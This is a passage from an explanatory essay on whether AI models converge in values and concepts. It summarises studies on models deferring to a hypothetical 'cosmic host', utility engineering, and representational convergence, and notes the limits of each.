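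The model did better in a bargaining game where players could reason from the layout. Two players each occupied a square on a board and separately assigned every disc on it to one player or the other. If they agreed on a disc, the named player received its value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of that value. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them. When GPT-oss-120B took one side against recorded human choices, the total was about 61. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearer player did better still, with totals of about 66 and 76 depending on which side it took. Strangers could also find a rule based on distance, although it works only if both sides see the same board.

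### How models respond to a cosmic host

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a post from March 2026, tested whether instructions could make language models defer to Bostrom's cosmic host. ("ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, and "ASI" for artificial superintelligence.) The models responded to 30 invented dilemmas, mostly three times each, by choosing between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms.

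Some runs began with a "constitution", a document of principles for the model to follow. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, six imaginary delegates helped to write it, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for the cosmic host. The main version stated 90% confidence that such a host exists.

Without a constitution, Anthropic's Claude models mostly put human welfare first, and OpenAI's GPT models mostly put reducing suffering first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms more often than the other companies' models, but it put them first in only 18% of cases and last in 66%. With the constitution, it put them first in 35% of cases. The constitution changed Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only three percentage points. It made Claude Opus 4.5 more concerned with suffering but not much more likely to choose cosmic norms, and it made GPT-5.1 less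 likely to choose them.

With 30 dilemmas and three runs, Gemini's 17-point shift is about 15 answers out of 90, and Opus 4.6's shift is about three. Gemini's is probably a real change, but Opus 4.6's could easily be chance.

Another version of the constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies suit many similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro shifted by 25 points, more than with the cosmic version. This suggests it was responding to the reasoning and not just to mentions of aliens. But the shorter document also dropped the rule that gave priority to preventing suffering, which may have led the model to choose cosmic norms more often.

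In longer conversations, most models returned to human concerns. Claude Opus 4.1, which was told to be somewhat sympathetic to the cosmic host, stopped defending it within about 24 turns. When three models from different companies talked freely, they kept returning to governance and institutions.

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes weaknesses in these tests. Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth, so it is hard to tell whether a model reasoned about a dilemma or recognised a familiar kind of story. Language models also produced most of the constitutions. The results may date quickly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were already less cosmic and focused more on human welfare and suffering than those of the version it replaced. Still, the differences between companies' models suggest that models trained on much the same text can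 end up with different priorities, probably because each company then trains them to behave differently.

The tests measured which option a model would choose, but Critch asks a different question. A model that always puts humans first might still correctly predict that strangers would call stealing bad.

### Do models come to want the same things?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found signs of convergence as models improve. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing on about 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They then fitted a utility function to the answers by giving each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The model's chance of preferring x to y is then

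P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability, with no gap giving 50%. The fit was better for more capable models, which means that their choices were more consistent. The researchers also compared the fitted values of different models and found that those of more capable models were more alike.

A serious weakness of the method is that the models had to choose one of the two outcomes. In one well-known result, GPT-4o appeared to value people's lives differently depending on their country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated that comparison with an option to value the lives equally, and the model mostly chose it. When researchers convert thousands of forced choices into numbers, a slight lean can look like a firm preference. This problem weakens the evidence for the reported exchange rates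 between lives more than the evidence that models grow more alike, because forced choices can still show that two models lean the same way.

Shared training data could explain the convergence, as Mazeika and colleagues recognised. Suppose that, on a question with two answers, a model gives the answer most common in human writing with probability a and otherwise picks one of the two at random, with equal probability. By the same formula as for Critch's respondents on stealing, if better training raises a from 0.5 to 0.9, agreement between two such models rises from 62.5% to 90.5%. The models would converge even if nobody else in the universe shared the human answer.

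### Do they form the same concepts?

Minsky expected different minds to arrive at the same ideas because some ideas have no good substitutes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) similarly proposed that, as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from words or pictures.

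To measure this, a researcher gives two networks the same items and finds each item's nearest neighbours within each network. If "dog" is close to "wolf" and "cat" in both, the networks share some structure. The score is the average share of neighbours the networks have in common. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models resembled each other more, and that more capable language models resembled vision models more. But the similarity between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is well above chance, which would be about 0.01 with ten neighbours and a thousand items. Huh and colleagues left open whether it counted as strong or weak.

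Later work has strengthened and narrowed the claim. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the codes had no common structure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same items close together.

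These networks have human sources in common even when one learns from pictures and the other from words. People chose what to photograph and how to describe it, and a bee would probably be interested in different subjects. Game-playing programs avoid part of this problem. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) studied a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network represented many concepts that human players use, such as the safety of the king. Because the program had not learned these concepts from people, they probably arose from the game itself. But people had set the rules and the aim of winning, whereas we would need to predict a civilisation's aims.

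Sharing a concept also doesn't mean sharing a value. A network that groups thefts together has a concept of stealing, but this doesn't show that it treats stealing as wrong, since burglars have the concept too.

Programs that learn without human examples, like Hu and colleagues' self-play programs, are the closest thing to strangers in this research, and they don't coordinate reliably. Language models agree more readily, but they have all learned from human writing. If systems trained very differently, without any human writing, also came to condemn theft among themselves, that would be much better evidence about aliens than any amount of agreement between today's language models.
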